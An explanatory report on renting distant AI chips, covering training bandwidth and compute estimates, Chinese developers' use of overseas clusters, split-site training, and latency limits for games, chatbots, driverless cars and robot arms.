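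One step takes 6 × 32 billion × 67 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 2,048 H100s need about 16 seconds per step. The model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). That makes about 230,000 steps, which would take six weeks on the assumed cluster.

One full set of changes, at two bytes per parameter, is 2.2 terabytes. In the usual method of averaging, the eight groups pass partial sums around a ring, and each group sends 1.75 times those 2.2 terabytes. About 31 terabytes cross the network at every step, which is about half the size of the entire training text. With 2,048 links sharing the load, this takes only 0.3 seconds.

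The traffic to and from the experts can be heavier still. In K2's successor, Kimi K3, each token goes to 16 experts in each of 92 layers, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report. The chips send each expert a list of 3,584 numbers that represents the token, which takes about 7 kilobytes. In one pass through the network, a token that takes up four bytes on disk can cause more than 10 megabytes of traffic to the experts and as much again back. Moonshot's software reduces this traffic by sending a single copy when two of a token's experts are on the same chip.

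Long delays between chips would do as much harm as low bandwidth, because each layer has to wait for the previous layer's results. If the experts were in another city, with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, the 92 layers would add almost two seconds of waiting to every pass. Even inside one building, the other chips have to wait for the busiest one, so Moonshot's software copies overloaded experts onto less busy chips until every chip has the same number of tokens to process.

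Almost none of this traffic reaches the customer. The 2,048 links between the servers can together carry about 80,000 times as much data as a customer's 10-gigabit-per-second line, which is nearly idle for most of the run.

### Sending the data and collecting the model

Customers use their internet connection mainly at the start, to upload the training text. Before training, a program replaces each token in the text with its number in the model's vocabulary. Kimi K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Two bytes can represent only 65,536 different numbers, so four bytes per token is a convenient size. At four bytes each, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes. Uploading them at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 hours, a small delay before a six-week run. A customer who collects text from the public web can also download it straight to the rented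 data centre instead of uploading it.

Video is much bulkier. A petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes, holds about 440,000 hours of it at 5 megabits per second and takes more than nine days to send on the same line. On an ordinary office line of one gigabit per second, it takes three months.

In early March 2025, four Chinese engineers avoided the wait to upload their data by flying it from Beijing to Malaysia. Each carried 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, 2025). Their employer, which the article doesn't name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers, planning to train a model there, and later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the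 report (*Malaysia is verifying media reports*, Fortune, 2025).

Published accounts differ on how much data the engineers carried. Huang and Lin write that the drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Tom's Hardware took this to mean 80 terabytes on each drive, or 4.8 petabytes in all. The largest hard drives on sale in 2025 held less than 40 terabytes, so the total was almost certainly 80 terabytes. That is 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary size for a portable drive.

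| What travels | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 terabytes | 56 days | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| The engineers' data | 80 terabytes | 74 days | 7.4 days | 18 hours |
| A video collection | 1 petabyte | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| Kimi K3's finished parameters, at 4 bits each | 1.4 terabytes | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |

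The engineers expected an online transfer to take months. For 80 terabytes, that implies a connection of about 100 megabits per second, which is slow for a company that can rent 300 servers. Its line out of China may have been poor, or it may not have wanted to draw attention with a large transfer. On an earlier trip, the engineers had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage. This time they split the drives among four suitcases so that Malaysian customs would be less suspicious.

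Distance meant more preparation for this company, but it did not slow the chips in Malaysia. The company's engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program before the flight, because they knew that large changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad. A company with a faster connection could have sent corrections as it went along.

### Who trains on rented chips

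OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. Five American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to the same analysis, and four of them rent some of it out. The success of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggests that renting does not make training noticeably worse, and it is much better evidence than anything a chip seller or a senator has said on the subject.

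Chinese developers have a further reason to rent, since Chinese companies own little of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates their share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. Tan reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s.

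INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, is a smaller case with more public detail. The Blackwell chips it has access to are in Jakarta, Indonesia, in 32 Nvidia GB200 racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. The Indonesian telephone company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the racks for around $100 million, only after it had INF Tech as a customer, PC Gamer reports, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation.

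Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the most important Chinese case and the least certain. Moonshot AI calls it the first open model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. It came close to the best American models of the time. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that it scored 57.1 on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 59.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9.

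Journalists and officials have given three accounts of the chips behind it:

- Bloomberg's sources said that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, and that these were H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Alibaba, which is also one of Moonshot's largest investors, denied supplying H200s but didn't deny the arrangement. Where the chips are is unclear, according to The Next Web.
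- The Information's sources said that Moonshot used Blackwell chips at two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers in different data centres, as Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* relates.
- Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a newer Blackwell model, and had used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

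All three accounts could be true, because a company can use different chips for each stage of training. In the first two, Moonshot used other companies' chips. Only Kratsios says it also acquired some of its own. Alibaba's careful denial makes the 20,000-chip arrangement the most believable part, but nobody has shown which chips Moonshot used for the main training run.

Moonshot kept looking for chips after the release. According to financing documents that Bloomberg saw, it signed a contract in August for 32 B300 servers in Qingyang, in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg put that price at roughly 350 per cent above the going American rate. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with the servers' owner (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). In November Moonshot was in talks with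 at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference, and was also interested in capacity for training (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

### How large a model 2,300 chips can train

Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are "orders of magnitude fewer" than it would need to train a new frontier model. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the plural implies a shortfall of at least a hundredfold. A short formula can test this:

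C = N × p × u × t

The total computation in a training run, in FLOP, is C = N × p × u × t, where N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. INF Tech has 2,304 chips. A GB200 chip does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed over a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds), C is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

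The least certain number here is u, because chips spend part of every step waiting for data. A well-run cluster might reach 50 per cent and a badly run one 30, which gives a range of 1.5 to 2.5 × 10²⁵. Training at 8-bit precision, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its model DeepSeek-V3, could nearly double the result.

The table compares this with well-known models. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemini and Grok 4. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. The Chinese models' figures come from the six-FLOP rule. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, but *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives no token count for the main run, so K3's row assumes the same 15.5 trillion as K2.

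| Model | Released | Training computation in FLOP | Time on INF Tech's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 days |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 15 days |
| Kimi K3, if trained on as much text as K2 | 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 weeks |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 8 months |
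| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 years |

INF Tech could thus repeat the main training run of GPT-4, the best model in the world in the spring of 2023, in about three months. Grok 4 is out of its reach because training it would take 25 times as much computing. A developer would need about 58,000 chips of the same type to finish that run in 100 days.

Tan's use of the plural is easier to defend for the training runs of late 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. On that trend, a model one year after Grok 4 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 125 times what INF Tech's chips can do in 100 days. This is an extrapolation, because the leading companies no longer publish such figures.

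But Kimi K3 also makes the statement look too strong. It came out two months after Tan's article and nearly matched the best American models. If the assumption about its training text is right, INF Tech's chips could do its main training run in seven weeks. Even with four times as much text, they would need little more than six months. So little computation might be enough because, in Moonshot's own tests, K3's design and data let it match K2's accuracy in predicting text with 2.5 times less computation. Larger models are also less reliably better than they used to be. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

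The formula understates what a developer needs because it counts only the successful final run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Transformer, calls experiments essential to be sure of the method before a long and costly run. A company with exactly enough chips for the final run would have to stop experimenting while it trained and would have none left to serve its customers. Moonshot faced a similar shortage after releasing K3, when it had so few chips for inference that it put new subscribers on a waiting list (Tom's Hardware).

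A company can train a good model on 2,300 chips, but it would need more to keep up with the frontier year after year. Tencent's 15,000 B200s, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, could do 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is above the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that Heim and Egan proposed for customer checks in 2023. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

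### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most companies that train on rented chips start from somebody else's finished model. Fine-tuning K3 on a billion tokens of a company's own documents takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation in its main training run. The harder part is fitting the job in memory. During ordinary training, the chips have to store each parameter, the latest change to it, and some running averages. This takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 terabytes for K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. The eight-chip B300 server described earlier has 2.1 terabytes of fast memory, so the job needs at least 22 such servers, which would finish the arithmetic in about an hour.

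Few companies would buy 176 chips for an hour's work, so fine-tuning is well suited to rented machines. Some providers sell it as a ready-made service. Applied Compute lets customers fine-tune all of K3's parameters remotely, but its engineers had to rebuild parts of their system because the model put so much load on communication and storage (Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*). Methods that leave most parameters fixed are cheaper and need far less memory.

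The 32 servers in the disputed Qingyang contract would be about the right number for this kind of work. Their 256 chips have enough memory to fine-tune K3, but would take more than a year to complete its main training run.

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training, and its traffic follows a different pattern. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program scores the result. The training software then changes the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Moonshot ran K3's attempts in sandboxes, small isolated virtual machines where the model could type commands without harming anything else. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot created more than 51 million of them during training and evaluation. Moonshot also kept experiments with tasks of up to a million tokens within a few hundred chips.

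This stage should tolerate distance between chips better than the main run does. Attempts at a task don't depend on each other, so the chips that produce them can work separately for minutes or hours and need new parameters only after an update. Moonshot pauses slow attempts so that it can update the model without waiting for them, then resumes them with the new parameters. A second data centre with a 10-gigabit line could receive all of K3's parameters, at four bits each, in 19 minutes, which may be quick enough if updates are infrequent.

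### Finding one large cluster

The main training run of a large model needs its chips in one place, and a customer may not find enough of them in any single data centre. A hundred chips in each of twenty data centres can't replace a cluster of 2,000. The shortage described earlier is therefore worse for companies that train models than for those that only run them, since inference can use small groups of machines wherever they are free. For example, neither of the two firms that reportedly rented Blackwells to Moonshot had enough chips on its own.

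Small clusters are easier to get. The largest booking in Amazon's Capacity Blocks scheme is 512 chips. If those were B300s, they could do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train DeepSeek-V3. A much larger cluster usually requires a negotiated contract, and often the provider has yet to build it. Indosat, for example, waited for its customer before it ordered the racks. Huang and Lin describe an investment fund that similarly bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia once it had secured customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia.

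These contracts last far longer than any training run. Chinese companies have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts, according to Tan. A 100-day training run uses about 5 per cent of a five-year contract. At Amazon's three-year rate for a B300, about $7.69 per chip-hour, renting 58,000 chips costs $1.1 billion for a run the size of Grok 4's and almost $20 billion for five years. Only a company with a steady supply of experiments, new models and paying users can fill that much time, so for others, renting a frontier-sized cluster is about as hard as buying one.

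Sometimes a customer can take over capacity set aside for another. Huang and Lin report that in early 2025 a Beijing technology firm took on the lease of 200 AI servers in Malaysia that the data centre had first reserved for an American cloud company. Such openings depend on luck, and 200 servers with eight chips each would still be a smaller cluster than INF Tech's.

### Splitting a run across distant sites

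A customer who can't get one large cluster might rent two smaller ones and connect them. The simplest arrangement puts a complete copy of the model at each site, so only the averaged changes have to travel between them. For K2, each site would have to send the other 2.2 terabytes at every step. The arithmetic for a step takes 16 seconds, but sending the data over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would then take 29 minutes, so the six-week run would last 13 years.

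One of two ways round this is a much faster line. To exchange the changes within 16 seconds, the sites would need 1.1 terabits per second in each direction, about 110 times the capacity of the 10-gigabit line. Companies that own the data centres and the fibre between them can build such a line. Google, for example, trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra in several data centres over its own network. A customer who rents from two unrelated providers will seldom find a link that fast.

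The other way is to communicate less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps without contact, and then the sites average their total changes. With eight groups of chips, the researchers matched the quality of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If K2's two sites exchanged changes only every 500 steps, the run would need about 460 exchanges instead of 230,000. On the 10-gigabit line, the exchanges would add nine days to the six weeks, or less if the chips kept working during them.

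However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging models that have learned different things can give a worse result than training one model on everything. DeepMind's first experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. The chips were busy 83 per cent of the time, so the long distances wasted little of their capacity. But the run used only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, some 8,000 times less than Grok 4.

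If The Information's sources are right, Moonshot has since trained a near-frontier model on servers in more than one data centre. The report doesn't give the distance between the buildings, the speed of the connection, or how much the split slowed training. Training across two buildings in the same city, linked by private fibre, would be much easier than training across Jakarta and Frankfurt.

Developers with plenty of chips may also have to learn to split training runs across clusters. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth to slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, either in a bigger cluster or across several. Better ways to split runs would also help renters, who could then do a large run on the smaller clusters available to them.

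## How far away the chip can be when someone is waiting

A delay of a few tens of milliseconds between the customer and the cluster makes no difference to a training run, but it can matter to someone playing a game. A robot arm reaching for a moving part has to correct its aim before the part moves out of reach.

### The delay budget

A remote chip is fast enough if

sensing + upload + queue + computation + download ≤ deadline

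The deadline for a response has to cover every step from sensing to action. A camera, microphone or keyboard takes time to register what happened, and the device then uploads that information to the data centre. The request may have to wait there for a free chip before the computation starts. The device then downloads the answer, and a screen needs time to show it or a machine needs time to move. An onboard chip removes the upload and the download, but its computation takes longer if it is weaker than the remote chip.

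The speed of light in optical fibre limits how quickly a reply can arrive. Light travels through fibre at about 203,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum (Brodsky, 2025, *It's Time to Learn About Latency*). Capacity's *Much faster than light* rounds this to 200 kilometres per millisecond. The request and the answer each have to cover the distance, so every 100 kilometres between the user and the chip adds at least 1 millisecond to the wait. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a customer in Shanghai waits at least 38 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Singapore, however fast the chip is. Real connections take longer, because cables don't run straight and every router on the way adds a small delay.

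The same arithmetic gives the greatest distance at which a chip can still meet a deadline. If the deadline is T milliseconds and everything except the travel of light takes R milliseconds, the limit is 100 × (T − R) kilometres. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds and 80 milliseconds of other delays, the limit is 2,000 kilometres. If the other delays grow to 95 milliseconds, it falls to 500 kilometres.

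The rough deadlines in this table differ by a factor of more than 40 million:

| Use | Rough deadline | Share taken up by the 38 milliseconds to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control in a factory robot | 1 millisecond | 38 times the deadline |
| Response in a fast video game | 100 milliseconds | 38 per cent |
| Driverless car, immediate reaction | 100 milliseconds | 38 per cent |
| Driverless car, planning | 300 milliseconds | 13 per cent |
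| Voice assistant's reply | 1 second | 4 per cent |
| Chatbot's first word | 2 seconds | 2 per cent |
| Coding agent's task, with 200 requests to the model | 1 hour | 0.2 per cent |
| Overnight financial simulation | 12 hours | less than a millionth |

The task in the first row can't use a distant chip. The program that controls a robot's motors commonly checks and corrects them about a thousand times a second. Even if the signal's travel time were the only delay, the chip could be no more than 100 kilometres away.

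### Games on a distant GPU

In cloud gaming, the game runs on a GPU in a data centre, and the player's phone or laptop only sends button presses and shows video. A button press travels to the server, where the game program works out what has changed. The GPU draws the new frame, an encoder compresses it, and the network carries it to the player's device, which decodes it and displays it at the next screen refresh. At 60 frames per second, a frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so a delay of 100 milliseconds puts the player six frames behind the game.

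The service has to compress the video because a home connection could not carry it otherwise. A 4K picture has 8.3 million pixels of 24 bits each, which comes to about 12 gigabits per second at 60 frames per second. *Systematic assessment of cloud game adaptability for network conditions and user experience* (Lyu, Wang and Sivaraman) measured a maximum of about 35 megabits per second for 4K on GeForce Now, Nvidia's cloud gaming service. A film service sends similar video, but it can store seconds or even minutes of the film on the viewer's device in advance (Wang, Lyu and Sivaraman, *Games Are Not Equal*, 2025). A game service can't, because later frames depend on buttons the player hasn't pressed yet.

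Most of the delay can come from the software at either end. *Dissecting and Streamlining the Interactive Loop of Mobile Cloud Gaming* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports delays of 112 to 403 milliseconds between a player's input and the response on the screen, even on good networks. A major cause was VSync, a signal that makes Android's graphics software wait for the next screen refresh before it passes a frame on. A frame could wait up to five times, which adds 42 milliseconds if each wait lasts half a frame on average. Li and colleagues removed some of the waits and coordinated the rest, which cut the total delay by about a third, to below 100 milliseconds. This saved up to about 50 milliseconds, as much as moving the server 5,000 kilometres closer.

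The lowest figure comes from Nvidia, which advertises response times "as low as 30 milliseconds" on GeForce Now at 360 frames per second. PCGamesN's *You can now get 360fps Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 performance* reports that Nvidia measured this in the shooting game Overwatch 2, and got 49 milliseconds for the same game on a PlayStation 5 Pro, a home console. A rented chip can beat a local one partly because it draws frames faster. At 360 frames per second a frame takes 2.8 milliseconds, while the console ran at 120 and took 8.3. Nvidia chose the game and the settings, and the server was presumably close by, since signals to and from a server 1,000 kilometres away would take up a third of the 30 milliseconds. Still, in Engadget's *NVIDIA's GeForce Now with RTX 5080 GPUs is a cloud gaming revelation*, the reviewer played near Atlanta on a server in New Jersey, almost 1,000 miles away. The distance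 added at least 16 milliseconds, but the reviewer couldn't tell the service from a powerful desktop computer.

Experiments disagree about how much delay players can tolerate. *Am I Playing Better Now?* (2025) reviews earlier research, in which the reported thresholds for harm range from 23 to 500 milliseconds and fast games are the most sensitive. *Don't Break my Flow* (Halbhuber, Schwind and Henze) cites previous work in which a constant delay above 25 milliseconds made players perform worse and enjoy the game less. But *Evaluating the Effects of Network Delay and Jitter on Gameplay Performance* (Cilley, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found almost no effect from up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. Its 25 players killed about as many enemies and shot about as accurately as they did without the added delay. The group was small, and the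 students had removed jumping, sprinting and crouching from their shooting game, which may have made it too easy for delay to matter.

Their players did mind uneven delay, known as jitter. Interruptions of 30 to 35 milliseconds lowered the ratings they gave as much as a steady delay of 100 milliseconds did, but they shot as well as before. This fits the result stated in the title of a 2023 paper by Schmid, Halbhuber and colleagues, *Small Latency Variations Do Not Affect Player Performance in First-Person Shooters*. Players seem to notice jitter well before it makes them play worse.

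Many players seem to find the delay acceptable, judging by the games they choose. In the region that Wang, Lyu and Sivaraman studied, the shooting game Fortnite took up 38 per cent of all playing time on GeForce Now, compared with 0.04 per cent for Hearthstone, a card game in which delay hardly matters. These players had the advantage of servers inside their own region, hosted by a local internet provider.

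### Chatbots, voice assistants and agents

People wait much longer for text. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a tool that puts a chatbot into online surveys, and reports how long participants would wait for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and a DeepSeek model. When the reply appeared piece by piece, the median wait for the first characters ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds, depending mainly on the model and the provider. Another 38 milliseconds would lengthen the shortest median wait by 7 per cent, which few people would notice. If the chatbot first has to search the web or a large database, the search adds hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, according to *Stream2LLM* (2026).

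After the first word, a chatbot only has to stay ahead of the reader. *TokenFlow* (2025) measures the quality of a chat service much as one would measure a video stream's. It assumes that the reader starts at the first token and continues at a steady speed, and it lowers the service's score for a slow start and for every pause when the reader runs out of text. An adult reads about four words a second, and current models usually generate text much faster than that. Unread text soon builds up on the screen, so the reader can keep reading through later network delays.

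A voice assistant has less time. In conversation, people typically reply after about 200 milliseconds. An assistant can take that long just to confirm that the speaker has finished, and it must then work out an answer and turn it into speech. A one-second pause is noticeable but tolerable, and the trip to Singapore would be a small part of it.

Coding agents, which are models that write and test programs over many steps, can call a remote model hundreds of times in one task. Two hundred round trips of 38 milliseconds add only 7.6 seconds to an hour's work, most of which the agent spends generating text and running tests. Distance matters even less for a bank that recalculates the value of its investments overnight under thousands of hypothetical market movements. Uploading 100 gigabytes of data at one gigabit per second takes 13 minutes, and the bank then needs nothing from the network until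 the results are ready in the morning.

### Why average delay misleads

A game service with a low average delay can still freeze. In *From Source to Solution*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) analysed about 200,000 hours of play on Tencent's cloud gaming platform, where engineers count any frame that takes more than 100 milliseconds as a stall. Networks carry each frame as many small packets. If a packet is lost, the system has to detect the loss and resend it, which takes at least another round trip. On wired connections, resending packets was the direct cause of 66 per cent of stalls. Over Wi-Fi, the main cause was long round trips.

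Distance therefore increases the worst delays more than the average. A frame from Singapore needs at least 19 milliseconds to reach Shanghai. If a packet is lost, the frame takes at least 57 milliseconds, and if the replacement is also lost, at least 95. That leaves 5 of the 100 milliseconds for everything else. A server 100 kilometres away could resend the packet several times in the same time.

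After a year of using better methods to avoid and repair such losses, Tencent delivered 99.87 per cent of frames within 100 milliseconds. At 60 frames per second, about one frame every 13 seconds is still late, which most players would forgive. At the same rate, a driverless car that makes ten decisions a second would get one late decision every 77 seconds. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds.

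*Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) applies a much stricter standard in its mathematical model of remote-controlled driving in New York City. Only one decision in 100,000 may miss its deadline, or about one every three hours of driving. The deadline for an immediate reaction is 100 milliseconds, including 5 for sensing and 3 for the final safety checks and the command to the car. A compact driving model needs another 5 to 8 milliseconds for work on board and only about 1 on a remote B300. This leaves more than 80 milliseconds for the network and the queue, enough for light to travel to a chip 8,000 kilometres away and back. However, the paper's mathematical model places the chips within about 150 kilometres of the car, because the mobile network may take up most of that time at its slowest.

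Newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in camera images and words and produces movements. For these models, computation is the bigger problem. The model that Parsa and colleagues examine produces its answer in 33 steps, and at each step the chip reads 16 to 23 gigabytes of parameters from memory, for a total of about 640 gigabytes per decision. A B300 chip reads roughly 5.6 terabytes per second in practice, so the reading alone takes 114 milliseconds, and the chip would miss the 100-millisecond deadline even if it were next to the car. Parsa and colleagues expect faster memory to bring the fixed delays below 100 milliseconds in 2027. Storing the parameters in half as many bits would cut the reading time to about 57 milliseconds.

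An onboard chip would probably be slower. The onboard hardware assumed for the same model is in the class of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that reads its memory at no more than about 1.8 terabytes per second. Reading 640 gigabytes would take it over 350 milliseconds. A B300 needs about 145 milliseconds for its part of the work, so it would answer sooner even with 100 milliseconds of network delay. For a large enough model, the distant chip can therefore be the faster choice, as long as the connection holds.

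When a human drives the car remotely, the network may also cause less of the delay than the car itself. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports tests in which the total delay was about 500 milliseconds, with nearly 400 of those coming from the camera and the car's steering mechanism. A car moving at 30 metres per second would travel almost 12 metres in that time, even if the network added no delay.

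Outages are worse than slow replies, because nobody can say in advance how long they will last. *EyeNexus* (2025) compares ways of streaming virtual-reality games over an emulated 5G network. The best had an average delay of 69 milliseconds. Another, made for ordinary PC games, averaged 237 milliseconds, but its delay exceeded one second for 4 per cent of the playing time. A robot that moves around may also send a request from a place with good coverage and be in a dead spot when the answer comes. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) therefore argues that a lower average delay isn't enough to keep such a robot working. In a war, an enemy can also cause an outage on purpose.

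### Uploading what the cameras see

Home internet connections and mobile networks mostly carry data towards the user, but a driverless car with a remote chip sends far more data than it receives. Six high-definition cameras at 30 frames per second produce about 9 gigabits per second of raw video, which compression reduces to between 30 and 120 megabits per second. Parsa and colleagues put the total, including data from laser scanners and radar, at 50 to 200 megabits per second and use 100 in their calculations. The driving commands sent back to the car need only 1 megabit per second.

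All the cars near a mobile mast share its capacity. A 5G cell in the New York model can receive about 250 megabits per second. A car making ten decisions a second needs to send 10 megabits of sensor data for each one, so the cell can serve two cars. Limited bandwidth also causes delay, because sending 10 megabits takes 40 milliseconds even when a car has the whole cell to itself.

The car can send less data if it does some of the work on board. It can run the early stages of the neural network and send the results, called features, which take up less space than the video. It can also run most of the network and send only a short summary of the scene. This reduces the data sent, but the car needs a more powerful chip. The table gives the figures for the large vision-language-action model, with onboard computing in trillions of 8-bit operations per second. The full 3,000 is about what one and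 a half H100s can do.

| What the car sends | Upload per car | Cars per 5G cell | Computing needed on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensor data | 100 megabits per second | 2 | 5 |
| Features | 25 megabits per second | about 9 | 550 |
| A short summary of the scene | 3 megabits per second | dozens | 2,900 |
| Nothing | none | no limit | 3,000 |

New York has about 2.2 million registered vehicles and 10,000 mobile cells. If a tenth of the vehicles were driverless and 45 per cent of those were on the road at once, there would be about ten per cell. That is slightly too many for 5G, even if the cars send only features. The next version, 5G-Advanced, could handle about 27 per cell. But ten is a city-wide average, and a cell covering a Manhattan junction at rush hour would have many more.

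### A small model on board and a large one far away

Many designs use both a quick chip and a powerful one. A small model on board keeps the machine moving safely, while a large remote model plans what it should do next. In the New York model, this relaxes the deadline for the remote chip from 100 to 300 milliseconds, provided the onboard controller can always react within 100. Parsa and colleagues tested 432 combinations of network, fleet size and division of work for the large driving model. With 2026 chips, none met the 100-millisecond deadline, but 293 met the 300-millisecond one.

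*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes CloudEdgeVLA, a system that splits control of a robot arm between a data centre and the robot. In the data centre, a model with 7 billion parameters processes a camera image and an instruction, and returns a set of numbers that represent the task. On the robot, a small vision network processes the current image, and another small network combines the result with those numbers to choose the next movements. The robot uses the latest numbers it has, however old they are, so it never stops to wait for the data centre.

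For this to work, the large model's output has to stay useful for a while. During training, Peng and colleagues gave the large model two images, one current and one from a random number of steps earlier. The small vision network always got the current image, and the system had to produce the same correct movement in both cases. An object's exact position in an old image is a poor guide to the right movement now, but the choice of object to pick up rarely changes. The training therefore encouraged the large model to represent the task and left precise positions to the small network.

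In simulated handling tasks, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded 92 to 98 per cent of the time without delay, depending on the type of task, and 64 to 78 per cent of the time with random delays of up to 40 steps. With the same delays, VLASH, a rival method that predicts where the robot will be when the answer arrives, succeeded at most 6 per cent of the time, and models with no protection against delay succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time.

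They also tried both methods on a real arm that had to pick up an object and put it down, adding an artificial delay to the connection. The table shows the number of successes in ten attempts.

| Added round-trip delay | VLASH, static scene | VLASH, changing scene | CloudEdgeVLA, static scene | CloudEdgeVLA, changing scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 400 milliseconds | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
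| 1,000 milliseconds | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

With only ten attempts, the difference between eight successes and ten could be luck, but the difference between 15 out of 20 and none is far too large for that. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, a distance that light in fibre covers there and back in about 200 milliseconds. An arm that copes with 400 milliseconds could therefore use a chip almost anywhere, as far as distance is concerned. But this was a slow task on a workbench, where an arm that misses can usually try again, which a car often can't do.

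*Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) describes another design, in which the data centre works out a series of movements and sends them to the robot in advance. A small program on the robot carries them out as long as the robot's position stays close to the predicted one. In simulation, the robot spent less time idle than one that stopped to wait for each reply. The researchers have not yet tried it on a real robot.

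Both designs still need a chip on board, and in the car example its size depends on how much data the network can carry. Sending features cuts the onboard computing by more than 80 per cent, from 3,000 to 550. That could save a lot of money, because hardware for the full model costs up to $8,500 per car per year and sits unused while the car is parked, which for a private car is about 95 per cent of the time. If the network can carry only the short summary, the car still needs 2,900 of the 3,000, so renting saves almost nothing.

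## Weapons and battlefield decisions

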